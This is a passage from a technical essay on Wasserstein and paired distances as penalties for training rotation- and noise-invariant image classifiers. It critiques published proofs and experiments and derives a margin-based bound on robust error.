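2. Update the critic's weights to widen the gap between the two average scores, with a penalty for breaking the Lipschitz condition.
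3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times, so that the critic keeps up with the classifier.
4. Hold the critic fixed and update the classifier to reduce its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the gap.
5. Return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 form the inner loop, which typically runs up to ten times for each update in a GAN. Each pass requires extra computation to train a second network.

The hard part is enforcing the Lipschitz condition, which stops the critic from widening the gap indefinitely by multiplying its scores. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) compares several ways to impose it. Weight clipping keeps every weight in a fixed range, which limits the critic's slope, but to an unknown value. If the limit is 3 instead of 1, the ideal estimate is three times too large. A gradient penalty pushes the slope towards 1 at random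 points between the two samples, but doesn't guarantee it anywhere. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the most the layer can stretch its input. This guarantees a limit, but Korotin and colleagues suspect it leaves the critic less able to represent the required function.

### How badly critics estimate the distance

Korotin and colleagues tested these methods on pairs of distributions with known distances. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function, then moved each point of one distribution along a line on which the function falls at a rate of 1, the fastest a 1-Lipschitz function can fall. The chosen function is then an optimal critic, and the average distance moved is the true Wasserstein distance. They built these pairs in 2 to 128 dimensions and from generated photographs.

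None of the methods reliably estimated the distance in high dimensions, and the errors included both overestimates and underestimates. The gradients were much more accurate. On images of faces, critics with a gradient penalty gave gradients with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the correct ones. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation did worse, but their gradients still pointed partly in the right direction. Korotin and colleagues conclude that critics can help reduce a Wasserstein distance even though they can't measure it.

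Exact matching on batches also failed in their high-dimensional tests, producing gradients almost perpendicular to the correct ones. That result doesn't apply to invariance training, because they drew the two batches independently, while an invariance penalty compares the same images before and after a transformation.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found a larger error. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic on the same two sets for 300,000 updates, far more than the handful it gets between generator updates in a GAN. Its estimate was still only about a tenth of the exact distance. In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters of points, the true distance was 6.92 times the estimate at the end of training,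 so high dimension can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the gap comes from how they scaled the results. A gradient penalty doesn't strictly enforce the Lipschitz condition, so they divided each estimate by the steepest slope they found in the critic. A single steep spot can therefore shrink the whole estimate. The division is justified, because a critic that breaks the condition can produce almost any distance, but it helps explain why they found only underestimates while Korotin and colleagues found errors in both directions.

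They also found that estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately didn't improve GANs. A different training method approximated the distance between batches very closely, but it produced blurrier faces than training with the inaccurate critic. The success of Wasserstein GANs is therefore poor evidence that their critics measure Wasserstein distances well.

Wang and colleagues' 2022 penalty relied on a critic, so they had reason to doubt its estimates. But a better critic would not have fixed the problem of wrong pairs, because its gradient depends only on where an output lies, not on which image produced it. In the table of scores, the critic's gradient pushes B's two outputs further apart, just as the exact matching did.

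For ordinary batches of images and their copies, none of the three methods has a clear advantage over the exact solver. Smoothing and slicing are more useful for measuring the distance on a whole dataset, and a critic is an option when the data arrive in small batches and have no natural pairs.

### A single target needs no matching

A Wasserstein distance can be computed exactly, without a solver, when all the mass has to end up at one point, because only one transport plan is possible. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (Eikenberry, Liu and Lee, 2025) uses this to make an existing network more invariant without retraining it.

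They freeze the weights of a pretrained network $F$, which turns an image into a list of features. They then train an adapter $E$, a small network with one hidden layer, that takes these features as input. The adapter should leave the features of ordinary images unchanged and turn the features of a rotated image into those of the upright original. Any later classifier can then use the adapted features, even if its training data contains no rotated images.

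For each image $x_i$, their first loss compares the adapted features of the original and of $s$ randomly transformed copies $a_k(x_i)$ with the frozen features $F(x_i)$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{s+1}\left( \lVert E(F(x_i)) - F(x_i) \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{s} \lVert E(F(a_k(x_i))) - F(x_i) \rVert^2 \right)$$

This penalty comes from the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions. The first puts a mass of $1/(s+1)$ on each of the $s+1$ adapted outputs for one image, and the second, the target, puts all its mass at $F(x_i)$. Suppose the outputs are single numbers, the target is 0.9, and the original and three copies give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Each quarter of the mass must move to 0.9, so the squared distance is the average of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, which is 0.0525. Since there is only one way to move all the mass to a single point, no minimisation is needed, and the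 squared Wasserstein distance equals a mean squared error.

This loss has none of the faults of the distance between whole collections. Each image has its own target, so swapping two images' outputs raises the loss. A constant output also raises it, because the targets are fixed and differ from one another. The formula comes from transport theory, but the same loss can be defined without Wasserstein distances.

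Their second loss does need a distance between spread-out distributions. Let $X$ be the frozen features of an original image and $Z$ the adapted features of one of its versions. Collect many pairs $(X, Z)$, then shuffle the lists so that each $X$ sits beside a $Z$ from a random image. If $D(X, Z)$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the true pairs and the shuffled ones, the adapter maximises the Wasserstein correlation

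$$\frac{D(X, Z)}{\sqrt{D(X, X)\, D(Z, Z)}}$$

The numerator is 0 if $Z$ has nothing to do with $X$. It tends to grow as $Z$ becomes more predictable from $X$, which requires the copies of an image to have similar outputs. The denominator stops the adapter from raising the score simply by spreading its outputs out. (The paper defines the correlation for distances of any order $p$, with a $p$-th root in the denominator, but only the square root with $p = 2$ makes it independent of the overall scale.)

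Eikenberry and colleagues compute these Wasserstein distances by slicing. They leave open why the loss works and whether maximising the sliced distance also maximises the original distance. Unlike the squared error, the loss lets the adapter output fewer features than it receives, and reducing 384 features to 96 hardly changed the accuracy.

### Results on rotated and noisy photographs

Their main tests used STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. They trained classifiers on the features of unaltered images, then tested them on images rotated by any angle or covered in noise. They also trained adapters with two other losses. SimCLR pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart, and HSIC is another measure of statistical dependence. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a classifier with one hidden layer,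 except that the network without an adapter has a deeper classifier to make up for the missing layers.

| Adapter's loss | Original, rotation adapter | Rotated | Original, noise adapter | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 98.6 | 71.2 | 98.6 | 58.2 |
| Squared error to target | 98.6 | 94.7 | 98.6 | 86.2 |
| Wasserstein correlation | 98.0 | 92.3 | 97.7 | 80.8 |
| SimCLR | 91.4 | 86.7 | 95.4 | 57.8 |
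| HSIC | 87.4 | 81.3 | 97.0 | 45.8 |

The squared error raised accuracy on rotated images from 71% to 94%, recovering most of the accuracy lost to rotation, and raised accuracy on noisy images from 58% to 86%. It also barely changed the original images' features. Eikenberry and colleagues plotted the distance between each pair of images before and after the rotation adapter. A straight line explained 96% of the variation for the squared error and 55% for the Wasserstein correlation, but only 4% for SimCLR and 6% for HSIC.

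They suggest that the geometry of optimal transport helps explain the difference. The comparison with SimCLR doesn't show this, because the squared error explicitly trains the adapter to preserve the original features and SimCLR's loss doesn't. SimCLR with the same error term might have done much better. HSIC is a fairer comparison, since it and the Wasserstein correlation both measure how strongly the adapted features depend on the image, and the Wasserstein correlation clearly performed better.

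The baseline, a classifier without an adapter, is also weak for anyone who only wants a robust classifier, because it had no rotated images in its training data, while the adapters did. Eikenberry and colleagues acknowledge that training a classifier directly on augmented features would make it invariant too, but they don't report the accuracy of such a classifier. The adapter's advantage is that other tasks can reuse its features. The accuracies are averages over random angles, so the robust accuracy may be considerably lower.

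The squared error failed on one of the five pretrained networks, a ResNet50 trained on labelled images, where accuracy fell to about 50% even on unaltered photographs. To explain this, Eikenberry and colleagues measured how often the unaltered image nearest to a transformed image in feature space belonged to another class. They measured it again after moving all the transformed features together, without changing the distances between them, to fit the originals as closely as possible.

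| Network | Rotation | Rotation, after fitting | Noise | Noise, after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 9.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| SwAV | 47.0% | 0.1% | 74.7% | 4.8% |
| Supervised ResNet50 | 46.4% | 13.1% | 77.3% | 41.8% |

SwAV, another network trained without labels, started with as many wrong neighbours as the supervised ResNet50. But rotation had mostly shifted its features as a group, and a small adapter can reverse that kind of shift. There, the squared error raised accuracy on rotated images from 50.4% to 81.6% with a linear classifier. In the supervised network, the features of different classes had become mixed, so similar inputs to the adapter had very different targets. The Wasserstein correlation has no fixed targets and still helped in that network, raising accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. One failure among five networks isn't enough to establish this explanation, but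 the measurement takes little compute to make before training an adapter.

### Data without natural pairs

A paired distance compares each image with its transformed copy, such as a rotated one, but many problems involve two collections of unrelated images. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise both the handwritten digits in MNIST and the digits in SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. No SVHN photograph is a copy of an MNIST digit, so a paired distance can't be computed.

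Matching features alone could pair a handwritten 3 with a photographed 8. Matching the joint distributions of features and labels is meant to prevent this, but it helps less than it should because the feature vectors are usually far larger than the label vectors, so the transport cost depends little on the labels. One solution is a critic with a separate score for each class, weighted by the probability that an image belongs to that class. This works much like the class-by-class distance that prevents a 1 and a 7 from swapping outputs.

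The networks were trained with 3,000 labels from each collection and used the other images without labels. The Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions was then measured with a standard transport solver, so the result doesn't depend on the critic's own estimate.

| Critic | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on SVHN | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 69.8 | 16.5 |
| Features only | 96.3 | 79.0 | 12.4 |
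| Features and labels | 96.5 | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| One score per class | 96.5 | 84.6 | 5.5 |

The network without a critic made no use of the unlabelled images, so the first row exaggerates what a critic adds. The last two rows are a better comparison and suggest that keeping the classes apart matters more than including labels in the distance. When Andéol and colleagues added two established methods for learning from unlabelled images, most of the critic's benefit to accuracy disappeared. The critic still cut the distance from 3.11 to 0.78 but raised average accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.0%. A final round of ordinary training raised accuracy to 96.7% while the distance rose to 1.97.

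The theoretical bound is infinite unless both collections have the same share of every class. It adds up one distance per class, and each distance is a maximum over critics whose scores can be shifted by any constant. If 3s are more common in one collection than in the other, a larger constant increases the difference between the two collections' scores without limit. The second dataset, PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, doesn't have equal class shares. The method still raised average accuracy there from 77.2% to 80.2%, although accuracy fell from 84.0% to 77.2% in the test that set paintings against the other styles.

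### Transport between pixels

Transport distance can also measure changes in the image rather than in the classifier's output. Lin, Dukler and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization*, treat an image as brightness spread over a grid of pixels. Shifting a thin line sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, so the usual Euclidean distance between the two images is large. The transport distance is small because the brightness only moves to the next pixel. They train the classifier so that its output changes little when the image moves a small transport distance.

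Their penalty needs no matching, since it involves only movements between nearby pixels. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $f$ is the classifier's output, it is

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right)^2 \frac{x_i/d_i + x_j/d_j}{2},$$

where the sum runs over pairs of nearby pixels, $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair and $d_i$ adjusts for how many neighbours a pixel has. The difference in brackets is the effect of moving a little brightness from pixel $j$ to pixel $i$. If brightening either of two pixels raises the output by the same amount, moving brightness between them has no effect and the penalty is 0. An ordinary penalty on the gradient would still be positive.

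The formula comes from an old result about training with noise. Adding small random changes to the inputs has, on average, nearly the same effect as penalising the classifier's gradient, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. Lin and colleagues choose noise that moves brightness around, and use the penalty instead of training on many noisy copies. Their full formula has a second term, which they left out of the experiments.

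They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 without any augmentation and counted how often its prediction changed as they slid test images across the frame:

| Penalty | Changes, horizontal shift | Changes, vertical shift | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.9 | 16.3% |
| Ordinary gradient | 7.9 | 9.4 | 15.6% |
| Transport gradient | 6.5 | 8.0 | 15.4% |

The transport penalty reduced label changes by 35% for horizontal shifts and 20% for vertical ones, although the training data contained no shifted images. It also helped against adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. Under the strongest single-step attack, the error was 44.3% with the transport penalty and 66.8% with the ordinary gradient penalty. But the experiments did not include a network trained on shifted copies, the obvious alternative when the transformation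 is known in advance. The penalty is also of little use for changes such as inverting an image's contrast, because they don't just move brightness between nearby pixels.

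## When can a simple paired distance replace the Wasserstein distance?

The paired distance equals the Wasserstein-1 distance whenever no other matching is cheaper than the natural one, which pairs each image's output with the output for its own copy. In 2020, Wang and colleagues gave a condition that guarantees this, which they call "efficiency". For a network $f$ and a transformation $a$, the output for each copy must lie at least as close to the output for its own original as to the output for any other original:

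$$\lVert f(a(x_i)) - f(x_i) \rVert_1 \;\le\; \lVert f(a(x_i)) - f(x_j) \rVert_1 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

Intuitively, a transformation should change an image only slightly. If it turned one picture into something closer to a second picture, a simpler change to the second could have produced the same result. But the formula compares the network's outputs, so whether it holds depends on the network as well as the transformation. For example, a 60-degree rotation can satisfy it for one network but not another.

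### The proof

Let $C_{ij}$ be the $\ell_1$ distance between the output for original $i$ and the output for copy $j$. Under the efficiency assumption, the smallest entry in each column of this table is the one on the diagonal, where a copy meets its own original. Every matching uses exactly one entry from each column, so its total can't be lower than the sum of the diagonal entries. The natural matching has exactly this total, so it is optimal, and

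$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - f(a(x_i)) \rVert_1$$

Wang and colleagues' published proof differs in two ways. First, it uses the reverse condition, that each original lies closest to its own copy. Either condition is enough, since a matching also uses one entry from each row, but they are not equivalent. For example, originals at 0 and 10 with copies at 4 and 17 satisfy the stated assumption but not the reverse one, because the original at 10 is closer to the copy at 4 than to its own copy at 17.

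Second, both the 2020 and 2022 versions omit the factor $1/n$ that turns a total into an average. Wang and colleagues left it out on both sides of their equation, so the equation correctly equates two totals. But with 1,000 images, the quantity they call the Wasserstein distance is 1,000 times too large. This matters when they add it to an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

The proof compares only entries in the same column, so it works for any cost function. If the assumption holds for Euclidean distances, it also holds for their squares, so the average squared distance between paired points equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

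The result covers less of the invariance score than it seems to. The score takes the largest distance over all pairs of transformations, while the assumption compares copies only with unaltered originals. For five rotations including "no change", it covers four of the ten pairs. The other six can behave very differently. Suppose a network has two logits and two images, with these outputs:

| | Unaltered | First transformation | Second transformation |
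|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, −10) |
| Image B | (10, 0) | (6, −10) | (6, 10) |

Both transformations satisfy the assumption, because every copy is 14 away from its own original and 16 from the other original. But the paired distance between the two transformations is 20, while the Wasserstein distance is only 2, because A's first output is right beside B's second.

### The assumption is sufficient but not necessary

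If three originals have outputs 0, 1 and 2, and a transformation adds 5 to each, the copies have outputs 5, 6 and 7. All three copies have 2 as their nearest original, so the assumption fails for the copies of 0 and 1. The paired distance is 5, since every point moves by 5. The Wasserstein distance is also 5, because all the copies lie to the right of all the originals, so any matching has a total distance of $(5 + 6 + 7) - (0 + 1 + 2) = 15$, or 5 per point.

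The two distances also agree in any number of dimensions if a transformation moves every output by the same vector. The average output then moves by that vector too, so no matching between the original and transformed outputs can have a shorter average distance. For example, the distances agree if a rotation lowers the probability of a "1" by 0.1 for every image and raises that of a "7" by 0.1, however close together the outputs are.

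The exact condition for equality is that no group of images can exchange copies and reduce the total distance. For two images, this means

$$C_{ii} + C_{jj} \le C_{ij} + C_{ji},$$

and similar inequalities must hold for exchanges among three or more. The efficiency assumption is stricter because it makes a demand of every copy separately. The exact condition lets one image's saving be smaller than another's loss.

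When the assumption fails for only some copies, the argument with columns still limits the error:

$$0 \;\le\; \text{paired distance} - W_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( C_{ii} - \min_j C_{ji} \Big)$$

Each term is how much farther a copy is from its own original than from its nearest original, so it is 0 for every copy that satisfies the assumption. The size of the failures therefore matters more than their number. For example, a confident network may give a thousand 3s almost the same output. Most copies then violate the assumption because they are slightly closer to another 3, but the paired and Wasserstein distances are still almost equal. A network with a constant output satisfies the assumption because every distance is 0.

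### How far outputs can move

In *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) study how much random movement it takes to break the natural matching. Their motivation was tracking identical particles from one photograph to the next. They draw $n$ points in $d$ dimensions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, then move each point by independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. They match the two sets by minimising the total squared distance and count the wrong pairs.

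If $d$ is small compared with $\log n$, the matching is very likely to be perfect when $\sigma$ is far below $n^{-2/d}$. Above that level, the number of wrong pairs grows roughly as

$$n^2 \sigma^d$$

until a substantial share of all pairs is wrong. Doubling the number of points thus quadruples the number of errors and doubles the share of points that are wrongly matched. In ten dimensions, $n^{-2/d}$ is about 0.38 for a batch of 128, 0.25 for 1,000 points and 0.11 for 50,000. These figures indicate how the tolerance shrinks, not exact limits. Schwengber and Oliveira (2024), in *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model*, extend this growth rate to many other distributions for a fixed $d$. They also prove that no method that sees only the two sets of points can have a better rate.

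In high dimensions, the efficiency assumption fails at much lower noise than the natural matching does. Kunisky and Niles-Weed prove that, for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the optimal matching pairs every point with its own copy up to a noise variance of about $d / (4 \log n)$. By a less rigorous calculation, they find that points stop being closest to their own copies at roughly the square root of that value. For 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the two limits are about 36 and 6.

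A classifier's outputs cluster by class rather than being independent normal points, which makes wrong matches more likely. However, a rotation may also move the outputs of similar images in similar directions, which doesn't cause wrong matches. Sample size still matters because adding images can only increase the number of outputs that each copy could be wrongly matched to. An assumption that holds for 1,000 images may therefore fail for many of them in a set of 60,000.

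### The check on 1,000 digits

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,000 MNIST training images and their copies rotated by 60 degrees. They compared three networks: one trained without rotations, one with plain augmentation and one with regularised worst-case augmentation. The last method trains on whichever rotation currently gives each image the highest loss, and adds a penalty on the distance between the logits for the image and its rotated copy.

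They also ran a harder test, in which half of the images were 15-degree rotations of the other half. Every digit then had a near-duplicate, so the output for the digit's transformed copy could easily be closer to the near-duplicate's output than to the digit's own. The distances below are their totals divided by 1,000.

| Test | Training | Assumption holds | Paired distance | Estimated Wasserstein distance | Ratio |
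|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No rotations | 0.5% | 218.0 | 152.7 | 1.43 |
| Standard | Plain augmentation | 15.2% | 42.2 | 38.1 | 1.11 |
| Standard | Regularised worst-case | 99.9% | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Harder | No rotations | 0.1% | 66.1 | 37.2 | 1.78 |
| Harder | Plain augmentation | 2.1% | 28.1 | 20.9 | 1.35 |
| Harder | Regularised worst-case | 71.1% | 4.29 | 4.22 | 1.02 |

If the nearest original were random, the assumption would hold for about 0.1% of the images. The network trained without rotations was therefore close to chance in the standard test and at chance in the harder one. A high number of failures does not necessarily mean a large error. With plain augmentation, the assumption failed for 85% of images, but the paired distance was only 11% above the estimate.

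The true ratios may be larger, because the estimates come from greedy matching, which can only overestimate the Wasserstein distance. For example, suppose the originals are at 0.5 and 0.9 and their copies are at 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. Greedy matching starts with the original at 0.5 and pairs it with the nearest copy, at 0.6, which leaves 0.9 with 0.3. The total distance is 0.7, whereas the natural matching gives 0.5. A greedy estimate can therefore exceed the paired distance, so a ratio near 1 does not prove that the natural matching is optimal.

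For the regularised network in the standard test, however, the ratio is probably right. Only one image in 1,000 violated the assumption, so the error bound above has only one nonzero term. Unless that image had an exceptionally large paired distance, the two averages must be nearly the same. In the harder test, 289 images violated the assumption, and we can't tell from the greedy estimate alone how close the true ratio is to 1.

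The test has other limitations:

- **Outputs:** Two softmax outputs are at most 2 apart in $\ell_1$ distance, so an average of 218 must come from logits or some other unbounded output. Wang and colleagues state the assumption for softmax outputs, where it may hold more or less often.
- **Images:** They used training images, on which the penalty had already acted directly. The outputs for new images may move further.
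- **Training:** The regularised network differed from the augmented one in two ways, the penalty and the choice of rotations. The test can't separate their effects.
- **Task:** Rotated MNIST digits suit this method unusually well. On changes of contrast in CIFAR-10, the same method scored only 37.4% on the nearest-neighbour invariance test in the 2020 experiments. That test isn't the same as the efficiency assumption, but the low score suggests that many copies were not close to their originals.

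Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the assumption "does not hold in general". In the 2022 version, they keep it and say they will give evidence that their assumptions are likely to hold in practice, but they omit this test.

### An argument that depends on its own success

The ratio of the two distances is closest to 1 in the network whose paired distance is already small. The average paired distance fell by 99.5% between the first and third networks in the standard test. Before that reduction, when a penalty is most needed, the paired distance was at least 43% larger than the Wasserstein distance.

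The triangle inequality explains the success. If every output moves by no more than half the distance to the nearest other original, the assumption must hold. A paired penalty shrinks these movements directly, so it makes the assumption hold if it shrinks them enough without crowding the originals together.

A Wasserstein penalty may not do the same. In the earlier example with images A, B and C, training on that penalty alone reduced the Wasserstein distance to 0 but left an average paired distance of 0.2. The two penalties led to different results, so they were not interchangeable throughout training.

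Wang and colleagues have a partial defence. They state the assumption for the trained network and use it to describe networks trained with the paired penalty, for which it usually held in their test. Training a network, checking the assumption and then using one distance in place of the other isn't circular. The argument is circular only if the proposition is the reason for choosing the paired penalty. The proposition can't show that minimising the paired distance carries out the same training as minimising the Wasserstein distance with less computation.

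### Paired distance as the better target

A stronger defence doesn't require the two distances to be equal. The paired distance is always an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, so making it small makes the Wasserstein distance small too. Eikenberry and colleagues use the same inequality when they train a decoder, a network that reconstructs inputs from their features. To bring the distribution of reconstructions close to the distribution of inputs, they penalise the distance between each input and its own reconstruction.

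The paired distance is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, and it adds the requirement that images not swap outputs. An added requirement can make an upper bound a poor substitute if it is irrelevant, but this one is part of invariance. For training, the difference between the two distances is therefore mostly an advantage of the paired distance.

Research on causality supports this choice of target. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) studies predictors that should ignore some feature of their input. It defines invariance as an "example-wise" property, meaning that changing the feature must not change the prediction for any example. Conditions on the distribution of predictions are necessary for this but not sufficient. Training on matched pairs enforces invariance directly, but such pairs can be hard to obtain. For instance, nobody can observe how the same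 author would have reviewed a different product. With rotations, however, a program can make a matched copy of any image.

Distributional conditions are still useful when there are no pairs. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that they increase invariance in practice and improve performance on data from new sources. But they can't recover pairs that the outputs no longer reveal. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) proves that, for random points in high dimensions, no method can identify even a fixed fraction of the true pairs once the noise passes a sharp threshold.

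The Wasserstein distance is still the better measure when only average predictions matter, such as the estimated share of 7s in a batch, because it gives a tighter limit on how far those averages can change.

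## Does a small penalty guarantee accuracy on transformed inputs?

A network whose outputs barely move when an image rotates can still get the label wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out with a theorem that turns a small paired distance into a limit on the robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training images,

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert_1 + \phi$$

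The training error is the share of untransformed training images that the network misclassifies. The image $x_i'$ is the transformed copy of $x_i$ for which the network gives the true class its lowest probability. The last term, $\phi$, accounts for the difference between training images and new ones. Training can lower the first two terms directly, so a bound of this kind would be a good reason to use a consistency penalty.

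### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- Every transformation preserves the label, and independent images stay independent after transformation.
- The efficiency assumption from the previous section holds.
- The usual conditions for a term like $\phi$ hold. If training chooses from a finite list of $|\Theta|$ possible networks, then $\phi = \sqrt{(\log|\Theta| + \log(1/\delta))/2n}$.
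- The choice of transformations that causes the most errors on the training images also causes the most errors on images in general.
- If a transformation changes a correct label, the true class's probability falls by a factor of at least $e$, or about 2.718. That probability must also be at least 1 under every transformation.

A simpler argument avoids the fourth assumption, which sounds strong. We can count an image as an error if the network misclassifies it under any transformation in the set. Each image then either is an error or isn't, and the original images are independent, so the standard bound applies to the robust error as to any other error rate.

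In practice, $\phi$ can be too large for the bound to be useful. A network with 60,000 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{1{,}920{,}000}$ possible settings, so with 60,000 training images $\phi$ is about 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, however small the penalty is. A separate test set avoids this problem. If the network is fixed before it is tested on 10,000 new images, the corresponding term is only 0.012 at 95% confidence.

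### Where the proof breaks down

The proof first compares errors on the training images. The robust error there exceeds the ordinary training error by the share of images that the network labels correctly when untransformed but wrongly under some transformation. For each of these images, the true class's probability falls by a factor of at least $e$, so its logarithm falls by at least 1. For all other images it falls by at least 0. If $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the true class's probabilities for $x_i$ and $x_i'$, then

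$$\text{robust training error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \log p_i - \log p_i' \right)$$

The right-hand side is the rise in average cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, from the originals to their copies. The proof then treats the loss as a 1-Lipschitz critic, so Kantorovich duality bounds this rise by the Wasserstein-1 distance. Finally, the efficiency assumption lets the proof replace the Wasserstein distance with a paired distance.

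The loss $-\log p$ changes too fast for this. Its slope has size $1/p$, which is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 10 at a probability of 0.1. This size is at most 1 only if $p$ is at least 1, which is why the theorem requires such a high probability. But a softmax output with finite logits is always below 1, although a computer may round it up to 1.

Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers only a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 1 for every training image under every transformation. Such a classifier has a training error and paired distance of 0, so the theorem adds nothing to an ordinary generalisation bound. Reading $f$ as logits doesn't help, because although a logit can exceed 1, its logarithm is not the cross-entropy loss.

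Part of the argument still holds under a weaker condition. If the true class's probability never falls below some number $c$, the slope is at most $1/c$, and the paired distance enters the bound multiplied by $1/c$, which is 10 when $c = 0.1$. Confident mistakes give the true class a probability near 0, which forces $c$ to be near 0 too. The bound is therefore loosest for networks that make such mistakes, where a guarantee would be most useful.

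Another fault in the duality step is that it requires the same function for all outputs, but the loss depends on the label. The loss is $-\log p_1$ for an image of a 1 and $-\log p_7$ for an image of a 7. In the earlier example of a 1 and a 7 that swap outputs, the loss rises although the Wasserstein distance is 0. We can fix this by leaving out the Wasserstein distance. An image and its transformed copy have the same label, so we can bound the rise in loss for each pair and then take the average. This argument doesn't need the efficiency assumption.

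The missing factor of $1/n$ also makes the upper bound $n$ times larger, though still valid. With 60,000 images and an average movement of 0.01, the sum is 600. The sum stays below 1 only if the average movement is below 1/60,000.

### The check on 74% of images

In 2020, Wang and colleagues checked the confidence assumption on 50,000 images, using a network trained without augmentation, and reported that it held for over 74% of them. Their other checks in the same appendix used MNIST and rotations. If this one did too, they can't have used softmax outputs to test the requirement that the probability be at least 1. The network's robust accuracy under rotation was only 28.9% on test images, and an image that it mislabels at some angle can't have a true-class probability of 1 at every angle.

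The figure makes more sense if it refers to the requirement that the probability fall by a factor of $e$. Roughly 30% of images meet this requirement automatically, because the network either gets them right at every angle or gets them wrong from the start. The remaining 44 percentage points would be images whose label changed after a large enough fall. By this estimate, more than a third of the label changes did not meet the requirement. For example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in a two-class network changes the label but is only a factor of 1.5.

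A partial success rate is still somewhat useful. Each exception adds at most $1/n$ to the error that the inequality doesn't account for, so the inequality would hold for those 50,000 images with an extra 0.26 on the right-hand side. But the theorem was meant for networks trained with a penalty, and the check used a network trained without one. The 2022 version omits the check.

### A bound that uses the margin

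Without the confidence assumption, even a tiny average movement in the outputs does not guarantee accuracy on transformed inputs. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.501 for every upright image and 0.499 for every rotated one. The average paired distance is only 0.004, but the robust error is 100% because every rotated image is misclassified. Robust accuracy depends on how far each output moves compared with how far it can move before the predicted label changes.

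Let the margin $m_i$ of a correctly labelled image be the true class's probability minus the largest probability of any other class, the same gap used in the first section to determine whether a label was safe. For the label to change, the fall in the true class's probability plus the rise in another's must be at least $m_i$. Both changes count towards the $\ell_1$ distance between the original and transformed outputs, so that distance must also be at least $m_i$.

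Now let $\Delta_i$ be the largest $\ell_1$ distance between the output for image $i$ and the output for any of its transformed copies. An image can add to the robust error only if the network already gets it wrong or if $\Delta_i / m_i$ is at least 1. On any fixed set of $n$ images,

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ correct}} \frac{\Delta_i}{m_i},$$

where the clean error is the share of untransformed images that the network gets wrong. This needs no assumption about efficiency, probabilities near 1 or the distribution of the images. Five images are enough to show how it works:

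| Image | Margin | Largest movement | Movement divided by margin | Can the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | No |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| D | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.60 | Possibly |
| E | Already wrong | | | |

The clean error is 20%. The ratios add up to 2.15, or 0.43 when divided by five, so the robust error is at most 20% + 43% = 63%. Counting D's ratio as 1 instead of 1.6 lowers this bound to 51%. Only D is at risk, even though B moved farther, because only D's ratio reaches 1. Counting such images instead of adding the ratios lowers the bound to 40%.

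For a large dataset, choosing a single margin $\gamma$ is often easier. The robust error is at most the share of images with a margin below $\gamma$, including images already misclassified, plus the average largest movement divided by $\gamma$. If 95% of images have a margin of at least 0.5 and the average largest movement is 0.02, the robust error is at most 5% + 4% = 9%.

The same argument covers the squared $\ell_2$ distance between logits, the penalty that Wang and colleagues recommend in practice but that their theorem does not cover. If the margin is measured in logits, the label can change only if two logits move by a total of at least $m_i$, and the squares of those two movements then add up to at least $m_i^2/2$. So we can replace $\Delta_i/m_i$ with twice the squared $\ell_2$ movement divided by $m_i^2$. In the first section's example, the logits of a rotated 1 went from 4, 1, 0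 to 2, 1.5, 0. The margin was 3 and the squared movement was 4.25, which is less than $3^2/2 = 4.5$, so the label could not change.

Dividing by the margin also removes the incentive to shrink the logits. Dividing all the logits by 10 divides the squared penalty by 100 but leaves the ratio unchanged. A low penalty is therefore evidence of robustness only if the margins haven't shrunk with it. Wang and colleagues reported how far logits moved in their networks but not the margins, so we can't calculate this bound for those networks.

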